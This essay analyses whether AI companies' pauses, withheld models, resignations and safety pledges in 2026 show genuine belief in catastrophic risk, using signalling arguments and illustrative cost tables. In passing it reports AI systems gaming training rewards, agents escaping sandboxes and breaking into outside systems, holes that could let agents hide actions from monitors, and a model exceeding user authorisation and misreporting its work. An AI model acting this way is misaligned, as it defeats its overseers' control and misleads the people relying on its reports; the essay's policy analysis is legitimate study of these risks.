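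Differences in emphasis, like those between Amodei's speeches and Anthropic's prospectus or the industry's commercials, don't prove that anyone lied. It would be more revealing if a company contradicted itself, for example by telling senators that its models could help terrorists and telling customers that they couldn't.

### What makes a warning specific enough to test

In September 2023 Musk told senators that there was "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all". Someone who put the chance at one in a billion could say the same, and no future event could prove either of them wrong. Two months earlier Amodei had given senators a more specific warning, that AI could enable people to create biological weapons within two to three years. This warning can be tested without waiting for an attack. Researchers can give one group of novices an AI model and another group only the internet,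 then compare how far each gets with harmless versions of the necessary steps.

A specific warning can separate companies that believe it from those that don't, even if issuing it does the company no immediate harm. Suppose a company gains 5 points from the attention any warning brings, but loses 10 points in credibility if it gives a date and the danger hasn't appeared by then. A believer who thinks the danger is 70% likely to appear in time expects to lose 3 points, for a net gain of 2. A non-believer who puts the chance at 5% expects to lose 9.5 points, so it keeps quiet. Both would issue a vague warning, because nobody could show it was wrong. Like a tied-hands signal, a dated warning works only if someone is likely to check it.

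Amodei's warning was harder to refute than its date suggests, because he said "could" and made the danger conditional on a lack of safeguards. The three years ended in July 2026 without any publicly known attack of this kind. That doesn't refute his forecast of what AI would make possible, since people may not have used the capability or safeguards may have stopped them. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, gives the forecast some support. The company added protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. But Anthropic was judging its own chief executive's forecast, and being unable to rule out such help is weaker evidence than showing that the model did help.

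Specific forecasts can still be wrong. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that within three years AI should completely solve robotics, prove a long-standing mathematical conjecture and consistently win programming competitions. None of this had happened by July 2020. He also expected OpenAI to solve the problem of adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool an AI system, by the end of August 2017, but researchers were still working on it years later. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years, but in July 2023 the company said it still had no way to control a superintelligent AI.

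Both men may have believed what they wrote. But Sutskever was asking for a much larger computing cluster and Brockman was trying to keep Musk's support, so both had a reason to sound optimistic. They also risked little by being wrong, because the public didn't see these forecasts until 2024.

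## Paused training, withheld models and resignations

Sutskever and Brockman faced no penalty when their private forecasts failed, but a company that halts a training run immediately loses time it can't recover. Anthropic and OpenAI halted or delayed work on their most capable models several times in 2026 and gave safety as the reason. In signalling theory, these losses are sunk costs, and they reveal belief only if a company with no fear of catastrophe would have been unwilling to accept them.

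### The model Anthropic kept off the market

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was too dangerous for general release. The model had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. According to Olson's column in The Straits Times, only a few companies that Anthropic had vetted, including Apple and Amazon, could use it. They were to help secure widely used software before anyone else got access.

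Outsiders could easily confirm the restriction, since ordinary customers couldn't buy the model, but the danger was harder to confirm because, as Olson pointed out, they had no insight into the model. By the end of August, Anthropic's customers could use a later model, Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) indicates that Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, was still available only to partners.

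Anthropic has not said how much revenue it gave up by restricting Mythos Preview. Its annualised revenue in May was $47 billion, or about $3.9 billion a month. If selling the model to everyone would have raised revenue by 10% for four months, the restriction cost about $1.6 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value in November. The 10% and the four months are both guesses. The loss would be close to zero if customers who couldn't get Mythos Preview bought more of Anthropic's other models instead.

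Olson suspects that the warning was partly publicity before a share offering, and notes that OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019 as too dangerous, then later released it without any disaster. More ordinary motives could also explain withholding a model. A company that sells a tool for breaking into computers may be held responsible for the break-ins, and one that is short of computing power loses little by keeping a large model from most of its customers.

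Anthropic bore other costs that spring without telling the public. In February it threw away three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning (RL), the training stage that rewards a model for good results on tasks, because the model had learned to game the rewards. In April it froze changes to its RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, for about a month. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. If each engineer costs $1 million a year, three months of the 150 engineers' time comes to $37.5 million, or 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. Postponing the features may have cost more.

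Anthropic described this work only on 31 August, so it can't have done it to impress anyone at the time. By then its models had broken into other people's systems, and the company had good reason to list everything it had done for safety. It also had commercial reasons to do the work, because a model that learns to cheat in training is likely to serve customers worse, and better security protects trade secrets.

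### OpenAI stops twice

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. The company's safety rules therefore required it to slow Astra's development until it had adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

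Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face in July and the evidence about Astra. The largest planned RL run was still on hold at the time of the disclosure, although smaller runs continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

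The second pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access got around a restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

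OpenAI ended that pause and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, but announced this only on 23 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it set teams of agents to attack its own defences. They escaped from their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, so the pause uncovered real weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risks, had separately found holes in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI says it has patched all the holes that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that neither group had verified the fixes.

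The two pauses add up to 25 days. OpenAI says its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. A rough upper limit comes from assuming that the pauses delayed all of OpenAI's future profits by 25 days. If investors discount future profits by 10% a year, that delay lowers the company's value by about 0.7%, or nearly $9 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was raising money in November. The true cost was probably much lower, because existing products kept earning money and smaller training runs continued during the August pause.

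The monitoring that OpenAI added may end up costing more than either pause. It uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which over a year would be enough to run that work for another ten weeks.

OpenAI also had reason to pause in order to keep staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several recent departures, including the head of safety systems. It quotes Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom, who thought more researchers would have left without a pause but still considered the effort legitimate. OpenAI's leaders could therefore have paused for two weeks to keep worried employees, even if they did not share the worry.

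### Anthropic's quieter pause

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its first pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its risk report. But on 31 August, it said that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after the incidents it reported in July. It had also stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and had briefly stopped its own. Most RL had resumed by then, but some of the higher-risk environments remained paused pending manual review or better monitoring.

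Anthropic had probably already begun this pause when it said that its models didn't require one. The statement and the pause are compatible, since Anthropic had stopped using certain environments, not whole models. But a company that wanted to use the pause for publicity would probably have revealed it before OpenAI took the credit. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second leading laboratory to reveal a pause.

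Anthropic is the only source for the dates and extent of the pause. It hasn't said what share of its training it stopped, so outsiders can't reasonably estimate how much the pause cost.

### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, which was an awkward time to withdraw a product.

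OpenAI lost fairly little time. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) dates the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, to 17 November. GPT-6.1 had been planned for October, so the delay was between two and a half and seven weeks. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale during the delay. If GPT-6.1 would have raised revenue by 5% for the full seven weeks, OpenAI gave up about 0.7% of a year's revenue.

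A company unconcerned about catastrophe would have had much the same reason to drop the model. An accountant who asks an AI agent to reconcile the books doesn't want it to change files without permission and then misreport what it did. Jain said that making the model more persistent at hard tasks also made it more likely to exceed its instructions, and companies routinely make compromises over trade-offs like this in ordinary products.

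OpenAI was willing to release a more dangerous model if it behaved better. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, and it was also rated "critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI expanded its monitoring, tightened its filters and sold the model to subscribers. The release makes it hard to read the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 as a sign that OpenAI feared where its technology was heading.

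### The delay to the next Claude

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a vast amount of data. He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects.

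Amodei conceded that smaller research runs continue and will make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company has paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, though models already on sale are unaffected.

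By the same rough method as for OpenAI, a six-week delay to all future profits would reduce Anthropic's value by about 1.2%, or $17 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. This is again an upper limit, because Anthropic can use some of the idle chips to serve paying customers, and demand for Claude was growing quickly. But its main competitor had released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two weeks earlier, so it was a bad time to fall behind.

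Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. The announcement also came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, too late to help sell them. But the November starting date comes from Amodei himself. Large training runs often start late, and an outsider can't tell a deliberate delay from an unplanned one that the company later described as caution. Employees could tell, and so could the outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to let in. Amodei also asked for federal legislation in the same essay, and lawmakers may be more willing to listen to a company that has already slowed its own work.

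### Whether fear of lawsuits explains the pauses

OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's halt of risky environments both came after the companies' agents had broken into outside systems. Further break-ins could bring lawsuits, subpoenas and anxious customers. Even a company that dismissed the risk of extinction from AI would want to prevent more break-ins, so the pauses may show only that the companies feared ordinary legal trouble.

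Defenders of the companies can reply that a company indifferent to the larger danger could have given up less by repairing the faulty test environment and continuing to train, or by saying as little as possible. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* notes that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

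Whether the reply works depends on how much of the problem a cheaper remedy would have left unsolved. Suppose another break-in would cost a company $5 billion, and it has three options. The amounts in the table are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Response | Cost of the response | Chance of another break-in | Expected loss from it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0 | 5% | 250 | 250 |
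| Make repairs while training continues | 20 | 2% | 100 | 120 |
| Pause for two weeks and rebuild | 200 | 0.5% | 25 | 225 |

A company that cares only about its own losses keeps training while it makes repairs. One that also thinks a break-in could grow into a catastrophe will pause training if it values the extra safety at more than $105 million, so outsiders can tell the two apart by whether they pause. But if another break-in would cost the company more than $12 billion, pausing is the cheapest option for both, and outsiders can't tell from a pause what either believes.

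OpenAI's August pause is close to that second situation. The attack on Hugging Face was already public, OpenAI's agents had also broken into four other services, and Astra was better at hacking than the models OpenAI had already released. Avoiding another scandal was worth a few weeks of delay. The same is true of Anthropic's RL pause, which was probably a smaller sacrifice.

Fear of lawsuits explains the September pause less well. An agent had talked to a chatbot, and OpenAI could have closed the gap the agent had used and resumed within a day or two. Instead, it stopped far more work than the incident required. However, OpenAI was under investigation at the time and its agents had already caused a public scandal, so it may have worried about the consequences of even a minor escape. No public break-in involving GPT-6.1 forced OpenAI's decision on that model, but the model's unreliability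 is enough to explain it, whether or not OpenAI feared lawsuits.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview three months before the July incidents, so it wasn't responding to them. It could have chosen a cheaper option, selling the model with filters against hacking, as it later did with Fable 5. But if the filters weren't ready in April, a company worried only about liability would also have waited to sell the model.

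The November delay is the hardest to explain in this way. During pretraining a model only learns to predict data and has no tools to attack anyone with, so postponing that stage does little to prevent the next break-in. Anthropic does have an ordinary reason to wait for better security, because a thief who copied the weights could do it great commercial harm. It has less of an ordinary reason to hold back a whole generation of models for the sake of alignment. Anthropic had also become a defendant on 12 November in a lawsuit that seeks to freeze frontier AI development, and voluntary restraint may look good to a judge. But it could have got much of that benefit from a public statement and a new committee.

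Even where liability is a poor explanation for a decision, the people who made it may have acted on a narrower belief than the one in the warnings. Most of these decisions were about hacking and agents that exceed their instructions. An executive who put the chance of extinction at zero could still take every one of these steps for fear of a botnet that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

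### What Coxon gave up

Jacob Coxon's warning cost him his Anthropic shares. He resigned after four months, and employees must stay for six before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. He would have reached six months in early November, shortly before the largest share offering in history. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

The size of Coxon's share grant isn't public. If the first instalment was worth $500,000, he gave up that much by not waiting two months to resign and post the same thread, on top of the future pay and shares that anyone who resigns gives up. Someone who didn't believe the warning and merely wanted attention would probably have waited. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, PC Gamer joked that maybe his shares had just vested, but Coxon left before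 his first instalment vested.

Coxon also gained something from the sacrifice. It made his warning more believable and gave reporters a better story. As Kantrowitz noted in Big Technology, a whistleblower can also make a career of speaking out, and someone planning to do so might treat the loss of $500,000 as an investment. That would be a gamble, because Coxon could not have known that his resignation post would get more than 100 million views. Sharma's got about 1 million, and few people outside the field remember it.

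He also kept shares in OpenAI, a previous employer. His warning covered both companies, so he stood to lose money if it frightened OpenAI's investors. Readers who think that talk of extinction raises valuations will conclude that he stood to gain.

On balance, the resignation is strong evidence that Coxon believes what he wrote. It is much weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because he made the sacrifice and the company did not. If one in a hundred of a company's 3,000 employees is frightened enough to quit over the danger, an outsider should expect a resignation like Coxon's sooner or later, whether or not the chief executive shares the fear. If anything, frightened employees have more reason to leave a company whose leaders are unconcerned. Coxon didn't accuse Anthropic's leaders of being unconcerned. He told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up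 with competitors, but he worried that it would come under pressure to do so later.

His forfeited shares do make him a more credible witness about his colleagues. Lichtenberg reports that two safety researchers who stayed at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported his account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". They presumably still held shares that would lose value if the warning hurt the offering. But safety researchers are more likely than most employees to worry about safety, and none of the three runs the company.

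### How hard the acts are to imitate

The table ranks these acts by how much a person or company without the belief would have lost by doing the same thing, minus what the act brought in. Coxon comes first because his loss was certain and probably large compared with his wealth, but his row concerns only his own belief. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's September pause could reasonably go in either order, since the restriction probably cost more and the pause brought less favourable publicity.

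| Rank | Act | What it cost | Best explanation without the belief | How hard for a non-believer to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | All his Anthropic shares, two months before the first would have vested | A career in advocacy | Hard |
| 2 | Anthropic's delay of its next model, November 2026 | At least six weeks; at most about $17 billion | A late schedule, fear of theft, goodwill from lawmakers and courts | Fairly hard, if the delay was deliberate |
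| 3 | Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Perhaps $1.6 billion in sales | Liability for hacking, publicity, scarce computing power | Moderate |
| 4 | OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | 11 days of work on its most capable models | Fear of another scandal while under investigation | Moderate |
| 5 | Anthropic's transfer of engineers and freeze on RL changes, spring 2026 | About $37.5 million in staff time, plus postponed features | Better products and protection of trade secrets | Fairly easy |
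| 6 | OpenAI's first pause, August 2026 | Two weeks of RL training, longer for the largest run | The attack on Hugging Face, pressure from staff | Fairly easy |
| 7 | Anthropic's halt of higher-risk RL environments, summer 2026 | Several weeks of an unknown share of training | Its own agents' break-ins | Easy |
| 8 | OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Two and a half to seven weeks without an upgrade | The model exceeded its instructions and misreported its work | Easy |

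## Promises to stop or slow down, and whether they bind

When Anthropic and OpenAI paused work in 2026, each decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. A promise made in advance could limit that choice. It would then be a tied-hands signal, meaning that the company would lose little by making the promise but a lot by breaking it. A company that didn't believe in the danger would avoid such a promise, because it would expect to want to break it later.

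### What makes a promise binding

A promise to pause binds a company only if it has a clear trigger, someone outside the company can detect a breach, and a breach brings a penalty that the company can't waive.

Suppose a company earns goodwill worth 8 by promising to pause if its models become dangerous, and everyone expects that they will. Pausing would cost it 30 in lost business, and the penalty for breaking the promise is 100. If there is a 90% chance each that the trigger is clear, that an outsider notices a breach and that someone enforces the penalty, the expected penalty is 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73. A company that doesn't believe its own warnings would rather pause than risk that, so promising would leave it 22 worse off (8 − 30) and it stays silent. If the company does believe them and values the extra safety at 40, it comes out 18 ahead and makes the promise.

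Now suppose those chances are 50%, 50% and 20%. The expected penalty falls to 5. The non-believer makes the promise, collects the goodwill, breaks its word and ends up 3 ahead. Because the chances multiply, a single low one is enough to spoil the signal, so a promise that nobody enforces doesn't bind even if it has a perfect trigger and a perfect observer.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, quote the company's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.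 Many readers took this as a promise to pause, even if other companies did not.

Anthropic's policy always included an exception. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it applied if a competitor had reached a dangerous threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also judged for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and its board could rewrite the policy.

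Anthropic mostly followed the policy in the early years, but it also changed the terms. In its online log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits several lapses during the first year, including finishing one set of evaluations three days late and leaving basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests. The company said the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, shortly before it first had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, it removed the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

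Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, thinks stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available (Karnofsky, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). He may be right, but a promise does little to constrain a company that can lower the standard just before it has to meet it.

#### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral pledge.

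| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, unless competitors lack similar safeguards | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every leading competitor has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker |
| Protecting models from theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain in writing how it has reduced the risks of misalignment | No longer a threshold |
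| Safety goals | Tied to capability levels | A public roadmap of goals that don't bind the company |
| Overall assessment of risk | Not required regularly | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models |

Williams and Freund point out that existing safeguards stayed in place. The changes affected what Anthropic would have to do later, when its models became more dangerous.

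Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason for the change. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds that the thresholds had proved blurry. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high either. Federal regulation had also made little progress, and the research institute RAND had described the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

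Karnofsky's other reason matters more for what such a promise can signal. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or pause, which could have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. When a company judges for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, the more it would be hurt by slowing down or pausing, the more reason it has to decide that the model hasn't.

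Events that month support both his account and a less generous one. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do an entry-level researcher's job, but admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that ability with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. Anthropic still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

Some critics complained that Anthropic had let people mistake a conditional pledge for a binding one, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund feared at first that the change would make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that competitors would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had already thought the company was unlikely to pause, and on balance they came to prefer the change to a promise that Anthropic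 wouldn't keep.

Anthropic's 2023 pledge is now much weaker evidence that the company believed its warnings than it once seemed. Anthropic lost some trust by withdrawing the pledge, but its revenue kept growing quickly, and a company that didn't believe the warnings could have accepted the same loss. The withdrawal is also poor evidence of disbelief, because a company that cared only about its image could have kept the pledge and continued to find that each new model fell just below the threshold.

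California's SB 53 now lets the state fine a developer for violating its own published framework, and the developer can't waive the penalty. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine may not apply to Anthropic's scaling policy, because the company uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. Anthropic can also still revise the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0.

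### OpenAI's framework and the joint pledges

In its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" if a model reaches a "critical" level of capability before the company has adequate safeguards. Stelling and colleagues point out that the framework doesn't address withdrawing a model already in use. Like Anthropic's earlier policy, the framework also lets the company take competitors' weaker safeguards into account.

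OpenAI applied this framework when it slowed Astra's development in August 2026. It could have set a slightly higher threshold for "critical" and continued, so the framework probably had some influence. But OpenAI also decided when its safeguards were good enough, and no outsider could require it to wait longer.

The most sweeping promise dates from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. The signatories, initially 16 companies, agreed to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, however, so it can keep the promise by setting them high or leaving them vague.

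Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to score the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the summit. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies lost many of the points by leaving out things that a competitor had already promised.

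No company scored above 50% on promises to stop if safeguards fail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored 50%, but Meta's promise covered only models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and xAI said only that it "may" shut a system down. The other eight scored 25% or less. The scores measure what companies wrote, not whether they keep their promises or how carefully they behave. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which would probably score lower on pausing.

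There is evidence on whether companies kept an earlier set of promises. Fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, although some may have protected them without disclosing it, for security reasons.

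#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: companies should press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

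The accord names no capability or level of risk at which anyone has to stop. Outside auditors might notice a breach, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty, although the signatories say it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

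Signing also reveals little about belief, as the list of signatories shows. Amodei signed, and so did Zuckerberg and Huang, who have publicly played down the danger. Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 extinction statement, but signing the accord meant promising only sensible management, which a company might want even if it feared nothing worse than a lawsuit.

### "We will slow down if others do"

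Most of the remaining promises to slow down are conditional. Anthropic, for instance, says in its policy that it will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In June 2026 it also offered to join a worldwide suspension if no competitor exploited it. The activist group Stop AI called such commitments empty words, Daily Sabah reports, and Marcus said the talk of slowing down looked like "pre-IPO marketing".

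A company gives up almost nothing by making a conditional promise if the condition is never met. Karnofsky doesn't expect the condition to be met soon, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But a company that believes its own warnings would make the same offer if it feared that less careful competitors would overtake it, so outsiders can't tell from the offer alone whether a company believes what it says.

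When a company promises to slow down if its rivals do, outsiders can learn more from what it does to make a joint slowdown happen. Suppose a joint slowdown would cost each company 20 in profit, and a company that believes its own warnings values the added safety at 100, for a net gain of 80. The chance of a slowdown is 1%, but a company can raise it to 11% by spending 5 on ways to verify that everyone has slowed down. The believer would spend the 5, because the extra 10 percentage points are worth 8 to it. A company that doesn't believe its warnings would keep the money, since it would otherwise be paying to make a loss of 20 more likely.

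The test works less well for a company in the lead. If a slowdown would also protect a lead worth 80, the non-believer would gain 60 from it overall. Raising the chance of a slowdown by 10 points would then be worth 6, so the non-believer would spend the 5 too. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to effort from a company that is behind, or to proposals that wouldn't keep companies in their current order.

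The wording of the condition also matters, because some conditions are easier to check than others. Nobody can easily check whether a competitor has "taken advantage" of a pause. Inspectors could check whether each company had kept to a fixed limit on the computing power it used for training over six months, if they could read data centres' power meters and count their chips. A company that wanted others to accept its offer would propose a condition like this limit and help pay for the inspections.

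Anthropic has made some of this effort. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic had argued that only collective action would work, but had not pushed for regulation as hard as that argument implied. In June Amodei called for mandatory testing by outsiders and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic also gave roughly $40 million to Public First, which is a real expense, but the group campaigns for stricter oversight in general, not specifically for a verified slowdown. OpenAI's president, meanwhile, funded a group that opposes state regulation.

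### Letting outsiders in

Most of these promises lack an observer, a role that outside evaluators could fill. Amodei promised in September to let them work inside Anthropic, and the company announced the first team, from METR, on 15 October 2026. METR is a non-profit that had found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems and had worked with Karnofsky in 2023 on the original idea of scaling policies.

Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. If METR disagrees with a removal, it may say so publicly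 without revealing what was removed.

Other evaluators have less freedom.

| Level of access | What evaluators can do | Right to publish | Known evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Investigate a narrow question | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| Second | See more information | Without approval, apart from removals they can dispute | None announced |
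| Third | Work with access like an employee's | Much the same as at the second level | METR |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company is working with Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

METR's right to publish is a clear improvement. Every framework that Stelling and colleagues examined in 2025 scored zero on letting outsiders publish their findings without interference. Anthropic didn't offer this freedom at first. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. OpenAI has promised similar access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers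 employee-level access*.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also work for a government that can punish the bank, whereas METR works by invitation. Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement, although people would notice.

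Even a small team with inside access could settle some questions that outsiders can't. For example, METR's staff might be able to tell whether managers discuss catastrophe when no reporter is present. A company whose executives privately laughed at the danger would take a considerable risk by letting evaluators in. The evaluators can report what they find, but they can't order Anthropic to stop.

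### "As long as is necessary"

On the day its shares began trading, Anthropic published a statement in which Amodei said the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (Hindustan Times). He also said it wouldn't give in to business or political pressure.

Anthropic told investors something more limited. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that Anthropic will not pace development on its own. It will admit evaluators whatever others do, but the other steps depend on the rest of the industry. Taken literally, Amodei's statement would require a delay whenever Anthropic lacks confidence in a model, even if its competitors refuse to wait, while the plan in the prospectus would not.

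The listing-day statement would be hard to enforce. It has no measurable trigger, because Anthropic decides when it has enough confidence, and American courts tend to treat such broad assurances as too vague for investors to rely on. Still, 11 days later the company announced a delay of at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else, which is more than one would expect from Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. Six weeks is a modest test of "as long as is necessary", and having to delay for a year would be a harder one.

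#### Whether Anthropic's owners could hold it to its word

According to Mowshowitz, a special class of Anthropic shares, Class F, will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. Ordinary shareholders will therefore find it difficult to make Anthropic break a promise to go slowly, but the founders would be free to change their minds.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, might restrain it. Under the scaling policy, the trust and the board must both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead with a dangerous model mainly on the ground that competitors already pose similar risks. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to ask for an outside review and approve the reviewers.

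But the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, and Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, without much focus on AI safety. It will gain control only once enough founders have left. Employees might side with the trust in a dispute over safety, but many own shares that a long pause could make less valuable, and they might side with the founders, as OpenAI's employees sided with Altman in 2023.

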